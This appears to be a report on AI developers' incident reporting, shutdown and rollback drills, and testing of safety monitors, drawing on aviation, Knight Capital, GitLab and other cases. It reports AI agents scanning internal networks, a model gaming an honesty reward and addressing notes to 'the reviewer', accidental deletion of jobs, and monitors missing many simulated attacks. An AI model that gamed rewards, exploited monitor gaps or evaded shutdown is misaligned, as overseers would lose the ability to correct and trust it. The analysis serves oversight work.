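An absence of reports is strong evidence that a company does not have both many incidents and a channel that staff use. It hardly distinguishes a safe company with a good channel from a dangerous company whose staff have given up on theirs, and if anything it points slightly towards the dangerous one. An empty inbox is therefore reassuring only to someone who already knows that staff report most incidents.

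The calculation also overestimates the chance of a report, because decisions to report are not independent. If staff share a mistaken idea of what counts as an incident, or have all seen a colleague's warning lead to no action, twenty incidents may be little more likely to produce a report than one.

To estimate r, a company needs a way of finding incidents that doesn't depend on reports, as the inspectors had with the medical records. AI developers can search their stored transcripts. Anthropic found four attacks in its evaluation logs, and it had not learned of any of them through a report from its staff, its testing partner or a victim. Four related cases are too few for a good estimate, but they show that fixing the reporting channel alone would not have been enough, because people cannot report attacks they have not noticed.

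Aviation has a heavily used reporting channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system but does not receive reporters' names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. At least two analysts read each report, and they send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act.

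NASA's aviation safety reporting system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, yet US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. Evidently, an industry can file many reports and still have a good safety record. If a regulator held every report against the company that sent it, companies would soon send fewer. NASA also warns against using its counts to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

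The comparison with AI is limited because aviation has a vast number of flights and a large professional workforce, so a steady flow of minor reports is normal, whereas a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. SB 53's incident reports also come from the company itself, which receives no comparable protection for volunteering its mistakes. A pilot risks little by filing a report and may keep a licence by doing so, but a company that reports an incident may invite an investigation, which gives it a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. An empty Californian report in January would therefore be weak evidence of safety unless something else, such as a search of the developers' logs, confirmed it.

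## Shutdown and rollback procedures that have not been rehearsed

After an alert, an incident report or a warning from a worried employee, someone still has to stop the AI system or return it to an earlier state, sometimes using a procedure that nobody has ever carried out.

People use "shutdown" and "rollback" for five actions. Stopping one run ends a single task, evaluation or training job. Stopping a model everywhere ends all use of it, by customers and the developer's staff. Withdrawing access to weights prevents people and programs from opening the files that hold the model. Rolling back a deployed model replaces it with an earlier version, so users still have a service. Rolling back a training run discards recent training and resumes from an older checkpoint.

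Each of these actions needs its own drill, because a company that can do one cannot necessarily do the others. Withdrawing access to stored weights, for example, does not stop a server that has already loaded them into memory. And after engineers stop every run of a model, new runs can still start if a scheduler has them in its queue.

| Action | Who must be able to decide | What people have to find | When the clock stops | What shows that service is back |
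|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | The engineer on call, at any hour | Every process the run started, and any queued restart | The last process ends | A clean run starts and finishes |
| Stop a model everywhere | A named manager or a deputy | Public services, outside clouds, internal tools, evaluations and derived models | The last server stops answering | Another model takes over the work |
| Withdraw access to weights | The head of security or a deputy | Every stored copy, backup and account with access | A key that used to work fails | Authorised staff can open the files again |
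| Roll back a deployed model | The manager responsible for the service | Every server that runs the new version | Every server answers with the old version | The old version carries the full load |
| Roll back a training run | The leader of the training team | Later checkpoints, and models trained from them | Training advances from the older checkpoint | The model behaves as it did at that point |

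It is not always clear who has the authority to order a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI plans to settle who may halt a run, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Finding every copy of a model can take longer than stopping any one of them. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the last related checkpoint ten days after the alert. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, which also leaves fewer accounts to block in an emergency. A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download cannot withdraw them.

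### Detection, decision and execution

The time it takes to stop a system has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the harm until someone learns of it, decision lasts until someone with authority orders a stop, and execution lasts until the last copy has stopped.

Suppose an AI agent begins deleting files it should leave alone. A monitor reviews transcripts once a day, so it detects the problem after 12 hours on average. The engineer who receives the alert needs three hours to understand it and get permission to stop the agent, and the stop command takes five minutes. The whole response takes 15 hours and 5 minutes. A drill that begins with a manager's order to stop would measure only the last five minutes, less than 1% of the total, and a faster command could save no more than that. Reviewing transcripts every hour would cut the total to 3 hours and 35 minutes. If the engineer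 also had to decide within half an hour, without asking for permission, the total would fall to 1 hour and 5 minutes.

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, detection also took much longer than the initial response. The incident was detected eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet, and responders needed another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause a flagged activity unless they can dismiss the flag within 30 minutes. This period starts when the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and responders may end the experiments themselves. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the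 page. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company's longer-term goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The rule's main strength is that it settles what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, on-call staff had confirmed that agents were scanning the internal network, so they could hardly have dismissed the alert as false. The rule would have required them to pause the run, unless they had counted the scanning as a false alarm because the run was a hacking test. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a timed drill showing that staff can meet the limit, and the rule does not limit how long execution may take.

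### Knight Capital

In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital noticed a fault almost immediately but had no procedure for stopping it, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

When Knight installed new software for sending share orders to the market, a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete, but engineers had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept trading because it no longer detected that they had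 been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Senior staff saw an unusual volume of shares building up in one account at the opening. The technicians had no procedure for when to disconnect the system from the market, so they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still had the old function, and they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

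Going back to the last working version is usually the cautious choice, but it can be unsafe if the systems around that version have changed. Knight's earlier version was safe only if it received no orders with the reused setting. A rehearsal would have revealed this only if it had included the new type of order, because ordinary orders would have gone through normally. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an older model while the tools, instructions and filters around it are still designed for the new one.

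Disconnecting the system would not have required anyone to understand the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it five minutes after the opening would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Allowing 30 minutes for the decision would have cost about $300 million, so a sensible time limit depends on how fast the system can do harm.

Knight could also have acted before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages.

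### GitLab

Rollback also depends on having a usable backup. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had four ways of copying its data, but on 31 January 2017 three of them proved useless for restoring its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that an engineer trying to repair the standby copy deleted files on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped within a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

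| Method | What GitLab found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup of the database | The storage was empty, because the backup program was the wrong version and stopped with an error each time |
| Standby copy on a second server | Engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair |
| Disk snapshots by the cloud provider | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Snapshots for the test environment | They worked, although GitLab had not intended them for disaster recovery |

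The backup job was set to send an e-mail whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they weren't properly authenticated. The last routine snapshot was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made another by hand about six hours before the accident, for unrelated work. GitLab restored that one, but copying it took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The company permanently lost about six hours of changes, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

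If each of four independent methods had a 10% chance of failing, three or more would fail only about 0.4% of the time. GitLab's methods were not independent, because it had left disk snapshots off, assuming the other methods were sufficient.

GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. Trying to restore one to a spare server would have revealed the empty storage within minutes, and timing a restoration from the test environment would have shown that it took most of a day. Similarly, a developer with many saved checkpoints does not know whether it can return to one until someone has loaded that checkpoint and resumed work from it.

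### Two rollbacks of AI models

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for all users.

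Detection therefore took about three days, the decision less than a day, and execution about 24 hours. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests had gone well and early users liked it. Deciding earlier could have saved more time than rolling back faster.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI had kept a working earlier version and could return its public service to it, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an emergency. OpenAI took a day for the rollback, partly to keep the service stable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did. In an emergency, the older model might have to take all the traffic at once, which a gradual change does not test. OpenAI's account also does not cover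 copies that its own staff may have been using.

In the other rollback, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview training in February 2026. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, since otherwise the model would probably have learned them again.

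A training rollback works only if the developer still has a checkpoint from before the problem began. If a developer saves one every 12 hours and keeps the latest four, the oldest is never more than two days old, and a problem that began three days ago will be in all of them. The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the further back the saved checkpoints have to reach. Besides the weights, engineers need the training program's internal state, its place in the data and the matching versions of the software to resume training.

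Anthropic evidently had all of this, and someone with the authority to discard three days of expensive work. But it has not said when it made the decision or when it restarted. A training team can discuss such a step for a day without putting the public at risk, but a team whose model was attacking another company could not. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and then resumed most of the work, so it can also stop part of its training without stopping the rest.

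### Fable 5

The best public evidence about stopping a model everywhere comes from a government order rather than a drill. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to separate customers by nationality.

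The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the service refused, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order had arrived. The refusal directed users to another model, Opus 4.8, so customers still had a service. Willison had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 p.m., so at least one person could still use the model for almost an hour after the company had announced its removal. If the danger had come from a customer, the announcement would have warned that customer while they still had access.

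This shows that Anthropic can withdraw a major model from the public in an evening. That time includes both making the decision and carrying it out, and some of it was probably spent on legal questions, so the technical steps alone may be much faster. However, Willison's log covers only one person's access, so it does not show when the last customer lost access.

McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that restoration took 19 days. The delay was due to government permission, so it doesn't show how fast engineers could have restored the service. McCann lists Anthropic's own products as restored and discusses outside clouds such as AWS and Google Cloud separately. A drill would have to include those clouds, because a developer depends on other companies' staff and systems to stop a model there.

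### What developers report about their readiness

The Future of Life Institute has asked companies whether they rehearse these procedures. In the late-2025 edition of its report, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had held at least one full live drill in the past year. The July 2026 edition repeats both answers and adds that Z.ai had successfully tested such a rollback within the past 12 months, including for models used inside the company.

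None of the other eight developers in the index reported a live drill. OpenAI wrote that it can roll back models rapidly around the world and cited its GPT-4o rollback, which took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the question. That rollback was more than a year old when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Anthropic referred the institute to its policy documents. Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey, but the published table shows no answer from either to this question. The other four companies did not return the survey.

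Z.ai gave its answer in a questionnaire and has published no plan or drill results that would let outsiders check it. The institute gives Z.ai a D- overall. Z.ai publishes the weights of its leading models, so a rollback can change what runs on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded. The missing answers are also ambiguous, since a company may hold drills and keep them private. But secrecy is a poor reason to leave the box blank, because ticking it would tell an attacker very little.

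A company that can stop may still choose not to. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

### Cutting the power

If a developer could not or would not stop a model, a government might try to cut the electricity to the data centre. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Brown University white paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

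The paper places a power cut last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first five are monitoring, cutting network connections and credentials, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator, and forcing other companies to disconnect the site from the internet. Each can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, the developer may not control every copy of the model, and the operator may be unreachable. The right building may also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller sites could do it.

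Even a lawful power cut might not shut down a data centre. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The equipment that would defeat a shutdown has therefore been tested in real use, while the shutdown itself exists only on paper. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

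Their paper analyses law and infrastructure rather than reporting a trial, and it considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a national emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. A power cut would also do little if the system could quickly restart elsewhere. Axios describes an alternative, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which advanced chips would run only with a valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

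### Tabletop, partial and live drills

Companies reasonably object that full drills cost money, interrupt customers and can go wrong. Knight Capital held a disaster-recovery test one weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

That was about a sixtieth of what Knight lost the following August. The test was also a useful warning that a faulty system could send bad prices to the market unchecked. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could do something similar.

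A company can learn much of what it needs without interrupting anyone.

| Drill | What people do | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario | Who may decide, and which steps or contacts are missing | Whether any command works | A few hours of staff time |
| Partial | Stop a test model, or roll back one region or a small share of traffic | Whether the commands work, and how long they take on a small scale | Forgotten copies elsewhere, and problems under full load | Engineering time and minor disruption |
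| Live | Stop or roll back the real service | The full time, forgotten copies, and whether the old version can cope | Conditions that did not occur during the drill | Possible interruption and accidents |

Tabletop drills are good for finding gaps in authority but poor for finding technical faults that nobody in the room knows about. A tabletop drill at Knight would probably have exposed the lack of any rule about when to disconnect, but not the old function on the servers. At GitLab, participants in a tabletop drill might well have agreed that they had four ways to recover the data. They would have needed a partial drill, with a real attempt to restore a backup, to discover that they were wrong.

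A company can run a live drill without an outage by switching its customers to an older model. Doing this for 30 minutes every three months would leave them without the newest model for two hours a year, or about 0.02% of the time. Anthropic's customers managed without Fable 5 for 19 days. The switch could still harm a business that had built a product around the newest model. Giving advance notice and choosing a quiet hour would help, but the drill would then no longer test whether staff can respond to a surprise.

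Real events can replace some drills if the company records them properly. The GPT-4o rollback and the Fable 5 suspension would both count as drills if staff noted when each step began and ended, which copies they missed at first, and whether the replacement model handled the load.

No drill on cooperative software, however realistic, shows what would happen if a model resisted being stopped.

The objection that live drills are disruptive is weakest for internal evaluations, which have no customers. Halting one partway through wastes some computing time and delays a result. The most serious incidents of 2026 also began in evaluations, so developers could start live drills there.

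## Why organisations keep safeguards they do not run

Many of these safeguards are easy to test. Comparing a hash takes minutes at most, and halting an internal evaluation does not disrupt service to customers. The time and disruption involved in testing therefore explain only part of the neglect. Sociologists and safety researchers have proposed other reasons, most of which can apply even when no one is lazy or dishonest.

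### What a test costs the team

The people who decide whether to test a safeguard often have to do the extra work but receive little of the benefit. Engineers lose working time now, and any benefit may be years away. Passing the test changes nothing visible, while failing it means the team has to repair the fault, explain it or stop work, which it would not have had to do without the test. The people who write a procedure may also have no access to the system. For example, a policy team can write a shutdown plan, but only the engineers who run the servers can try it.

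Suppose a drill of an emergency shutdown would take $20,000 of a team's time. The procedure has a 20% chance of containing a hidden fault, which the drill would find and the team could repair for $50,000. The company has a 5% chance of needing the procedure this year. If the procedure fails then, the company loses $10 million, of which the team bears $200,000 through lost bonuses and a smaller budget.

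| | For the team | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the drill and any repair | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result of holding the drill | −$28,000 | +$70,000 |

Skipping the drill is rational for the team but bad for the company. The team will rarely see the harm, because the chance of a loss in any year is only 1% (20% of 5%). If a hundred such teams skipped their drills, about 99 would get through the year without trouble. Together the teams would save $3 million, but the company would lose $10 million on average.

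With these figures, the drill is worthwhile for anyone who stands to lose more than $3 million from a failure. A company couldn't realistically make a team liable for that much, but it could pay for the drill and the repair. The team would then gain $2,000 on average by cooperating. That incentive would disappear if managers penalised the team $10,000 for each fault it found.

Like the team, a company can have too little at stake to justify the drill when the harm falls on others, as it did in the 2026 attacks on outside organisations. If outsiders bore $8 million of the $10 million loss, the company would lose only $2 million, and skipping the drill would be rational.

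Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger, NASA's safety staff relied for money and authority on the agency they were checking, and they could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers' assessments. After the accident, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

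### Safeguards adopted for legitimacy

These incentives explain why a team skips a test, but not why the company wrote the procedure. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the policies, departments and programmes that society considers proper. Doing so brings them trust, money and protection from claims of negligence, whether or not it improves their work.

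Such rules are general, so following them closely would often get in the way of daily work, which is full of particular cases. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while people work in whatever way is practical. Managers and outsiders assume that everyone acts in good faith. Inspection would threaten that assumption, so Meyer and Rowan predict that these organisations will "seek to minimize inspection and evaluation by both internal managers and external constituents". On this view, managers may avoid even a free test, because a bad result could discredit a safeguard whose main value to them is that people believe in it.

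Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. It is easier, for instance, to inspect a car than to judge what a school has taught. Protection against rare disasters is even harder to judge, because an organisation can go years without an accident whether or not its safeguards work.

Their paper presents a theory, illustrated with schools, hospitals and public agencies. It proposes experiments but does not report any. One of its predictions is that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice. METR's comparison found that the safety policies of AI developers have many elements in common, but the companies publish too little about what they do to test whether they differ in practice.

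### Plans without experience

Managers may also sincerely believe in a plan that could not work. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) examines the response to the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, had a 248-page contingency plan with a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Its planners assumed light winds, good visibility, faultless communication and perfect coordination between agencies. They expected crews to recover half the oil at sea and only about 5% to remain in the environment.

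On the day of the spill, Alyeska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000. The barge that was supposed to carry floating barriers to the tanker had been unloaded, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had made it unsafe to approach the tanker.

In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents", which have no chance of succeeding but reassure organisations and the public that someone is in control. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he explained that planners arrived at the Alaskan figures by taking assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters, where a clean-up can succeed, and applying them to a huge spill. An AI developer could make the same mistake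 by assuming that it can withdraw a model from several other companies' clouds because it once stopped a model on its own servers.

Clarke's explanation is that companies and officials shared a belief that a major spill could not happen, which twelve years without a catastrophe had probably strengthened. Clarke rejects greed as a sufficient explanation because state regulators, who earned no profit from the oil, had approved the plan. The study relies partly on about twenty interviews, many with people who had reason to shift the blame, but the evidence for the approved plan and the missing dispersant does not depend on anyone's memory.

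### Records made for inspectors

An inspector usually cannot watch dangerous work all day, so asks for records, and organisations learn to produce them. Power's *The Audit Society* traces the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Power argues that auditors tend to check an organisation's system of control rather than the work itself, which encourages organisations to make that system easy to audit. At Buncefield, for example, auditors checked that the site had safety systems but not whether those systems worked.

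In HindSight (2017), a magazine about air traffic safety, the intensive-care doctor Carl Horsley gave rare figures on how much people use policy documents. Horsley's organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. About 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting when their own authors opened them. Horsley wrote that staff often produce such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and that the organisation can point to them after an incident. The figures cover only one organisation, but they record what people did rather than what they remembered doing.

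Organisations have internal reasons for keeping such safeguards, as well as outside inspection. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) separate activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that the activities are mainly a performance, and that organisations offer evidence that the activities took place instead of evidence that they prevent injuries, which is extremely difficult to obtain. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave three motives other than preventing injuries. One is showing outsiders that a workplace is safe. The other two, showing colleagues that one cares and keeping the management system running, don't need an outside audience.

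In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and often could not state an objective for them. It was harder for them to physically change the workplace. The study supports the theory, though two of the three researchers had also proposed it.

A safety document can also serve its purpose before any danger arises. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) describes safety documents that allow work to start despite an obstacle such as a contractual requirement. People who wanted the document for that reason have no further use for it once the work has begun.

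### Warnings that become normal

People can run a control on schedule and still stop responding to what it finds. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how this happened with the O-rings that sealed the joints of Challenger's booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to the rings. When some came back damaged, they analysed the problem and judged it acceptable because a second ring would hold if the first failed. That decision became a precedent for accepting more damage later, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

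The warnings were easy to misread. Some shuttle flights damaged the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, but later flights caused no damage, which suggested that repairs had worked. The worst damage until then came after three unusually cold nights in January 1985, but engineers thought such weather was unlikely to return. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight, and engineers took the regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. Challenger launched in colder weather in January 1986 and broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

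Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed every launch rule before the Challenger accident, although many people concluded that they had knowingly put the schedule before safety. The engineers who opposed Challenger's last launch had repeatedly recommended going ahead with earlier ones, and managers who thought the morning too cold could have waited for a warmer launch window that afternoon. The schedule still mattered. Once NASA had declared the shuttle "operational", reviews continued, but engineers could not interrupt flights for tests to find out why the booster joint behaved as it did.

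Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when staff running a hacking test had reason to see hacking as normal.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each theory predicts that a different group of controls will go unrun.

| Explanation | What is most likely to go unrun | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Costly tests that mostly benefit someone else | The team runs the test once someone else pays for it and for repairs |
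| Legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Controls that outsiders expect but cannot easily judge | Managers resist even a free test because of what it might reveal |
| Plans without experience (Clarke) | Responses to disasters larger than anyone has faced | Planners took their figures from smaller emergencies and believe them |
| Audit (Power) | Anything auditors do not ask about | Activity rises before an audit and follows the auditor's checklist |
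| Performing safety (Rae and Provan) | Physical tests that nobody will see | Meetings and forms continue without outside pressure, but staff cannot explain how they prevent harm |
| Normalised warnings (Vaughan) | Investigations of alerts, while routine checks continue | Limits widen over time, and each decision cites an earlier one |

To find out why a control is never tested, an investigator could first offer to pay for a test, supply the staff and protect the team from blame. If the team accepts, incentives were probably the main obstacle. If managers still refuse, the investigator could ask who would see the result, since being willing to test only in private would suggest that they are worried about legitimacy. If everyone readily agrees and is then surprised when the control fails, they probably believed in an unrealistic plan.

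The causes can also combine, and a company may leave different controls unused for different reasons. OpenAI's executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule, which fits the incentive explanation. Anthropic's unsearched logs fit Clarke's explanation better, because the company's mistaken belief that its tests were offline resembles the confidence Clarke found in Alaska.

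These theories are based largely on failures, so they may make neglect seem more inevitable than it is. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) uses air traffic control as a contrasting case of a system that mostly gets things right. An explanation that fitted air traffic control as well as NASA would do little to predict which controls an organisation neglects.

### When a paper plan helps

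Writing a plan can improve an emergency response even if nobody rehearses it, because people settle questions in advance that could take hours later. At Knight Capital, one written sentence telling technicians when to disconnect the trading system might have saved much of the money the firm lost. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's *Mission Improbable*, notes that the book also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

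The benefit of writing a plan depends on who writes it and what they do as a result. Engineers who would have to stop a model may notice, while writing, that they lack a password or have no contact at a cloud provider, and fix the problem the same day. A consultant adapting a template probably would not notice. Even Alyeska's plan could have been useful if someone had checked it against the warehouse, where the shortage of dispersant was visible without a drill. A plan alone is most useful for settling who has authority and what supplies people need. It is much weaker evidence that a technical step will work or that people can complete it in time.

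An unrealistic plan can make matters worse. Guillén criticises Clarke for wavering between saying that such plans have no effect and saying that they make organisations less vigilant, and suspects that the second is right. Alyeska did weaken its spill response team in the early 1980s, although Clarke attributes this to confidence in the whole system rather than in the plan. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call the wider problem of safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance "probative blindness". Marking a plan "never rehearsed" would reduce the danger with almost no effort.

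An organisation can also end up keeping a commitment it made for appearances. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who publicly support a formal structure often work behind the scenes to make it function. They took no position on whether organisations that decouple their formal structure from practice are less effective overall. An engineer can cite a published promise when asking for a budget to keep it. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, even if it wrote the framework mainly to impress outsiders.

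A company can rewrite a promise more easily than it can change how it works, and four leading AI developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A promise to "maintain robust shutdown capabilities" commits nobody to a specific action. Behaviour is more likely to change if the company promises that a named manager will hold a drill by March, because colleagues can tell in April whether it happened.

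### Procedures to delete

Some procedures are not worth testing because following them would protect nobody. Provan told the inspectors about a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product. Checking whether gardeners followed it would waste more time.

Safety researchers use the term "clutter" for safety activities that take time and attention without protecting workers. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study of North American construction, where serious injuries and deaths have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. The researchers put much of the blame on clutter. That is plausible, but the figures would also level off if companies had already removed the hazards that were easiest to control.

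Staff are better at judging which procedures waste their time than which ones prevent rare harm. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed healthcare staff in Britain and Australia. They often named paperwork and duplication as low value, and also named intentional rounding, in which nurses check on patients at set times. Each round interrupts a nurse's other work, but the nurse may never know which check prevented a fall.

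Before deleting a procedure, its owner should be able to say what harm it was meant to prevent, how it would do so, and what else would prevent that harm. If nobody can plausibly explain how the procedure helps, or if another tested control does the same job, deleting the procedure is better than testing it. Rare use alone does not justify deletion, because an emergency procedure may go unused for years and still be essential. Some of the documents that Horsley's colleagues hardly ever opened may cover rare emergencies.

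Removing a control can improve safety even when nothing replaces it. The emergency stop button on the control-room screen at Buncefield was not connected, so removing it would not have reduced protection, and the supervisors would have learned that they had no emergency stop.

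## How a developer can test its own safeguards

After a developer has deleted the procedures that protect nobody, it still has to find out whether the others work. It can test monitors and filters by planting harmless examples of what they should catch. It can also deliberately break parts of a live system to see how people and systems cope when something they rely on disappears. To keep the testing going after the initial enthusiasm fades, it can block risky work until a check has passed and treat old test results as expired.

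### Planted tests

A planted test takes five steps.

1. Write down the bad case, who or what should react to it, and how quickly.
2. Make the case harmless, and tell one person who can call off the response.
3. Insert it where real cases enter, so that it has to pass through every stage.
4. Record whether each stage reacted and how long it took.
5. Tell staff it was a test, repair whatever failed, and repeat with a new case.

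Airport security staff face planted tests every day. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and once the screener responds, it displays a message that the threat was fake.

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered bags. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, because people who almost never find anything give up each search sooner. Showing screeners fake threats makes targets less rare and lets managers measure how many each screener misses.

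Software engineers often have to approve a coding agent's commands before it can run them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, rates this review as weak, probably because nearly every command is harmless and the engineers have become less cautious.

Fake images test only the person watching the screen. In 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and staff reportedly missed 67 of 70 attempts. US airports had already been using fake images for years. The government kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell which step failed, but a checkpoint evidently needs tests of the whole route from the door to the gate.

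In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing its monitoring by hiding five transcripts of staged misconduct in a day's ordinary traffic. A monitor reads the traffic first. A second stage discards about 95% of the monitor's flags as likely false alarms and sends summaries of the rest to a researcher. The current monitor flagged all five transcripts when Anthropic tested it separately, but the second stage passed on only four.

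Five cases are enough to show that the second stage misses some events, but too few to estimate how often. With one miss in five, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 66%. The problem also affected real incidents. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and the monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the second stage of its other main monitor.

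The difficulty of the planted cases can matter more than their number. In the February report, a monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic examples and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include misconduct. Axios reports that in a harder test, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks, and it caught only eight in all ten runs.

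Axios also gives an overall catch rate of 50%, which apparently counts an attack as caught if any of the ten trials caught it. The monitoring must have caught the remaining 12 attacks between one and nine times each. The average for a single trial therefore lies between 23% and 47%:

(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 23%, and (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 47%

Running the monitor several times on each transcript would help with the 12 attacks it caught only some of the time, but would do little for the 20 it never caught. Those need a better monitor or a different safeguard. Repeating the trials and reporting results for each attack revealed this difference, which an average alone would have hidden.

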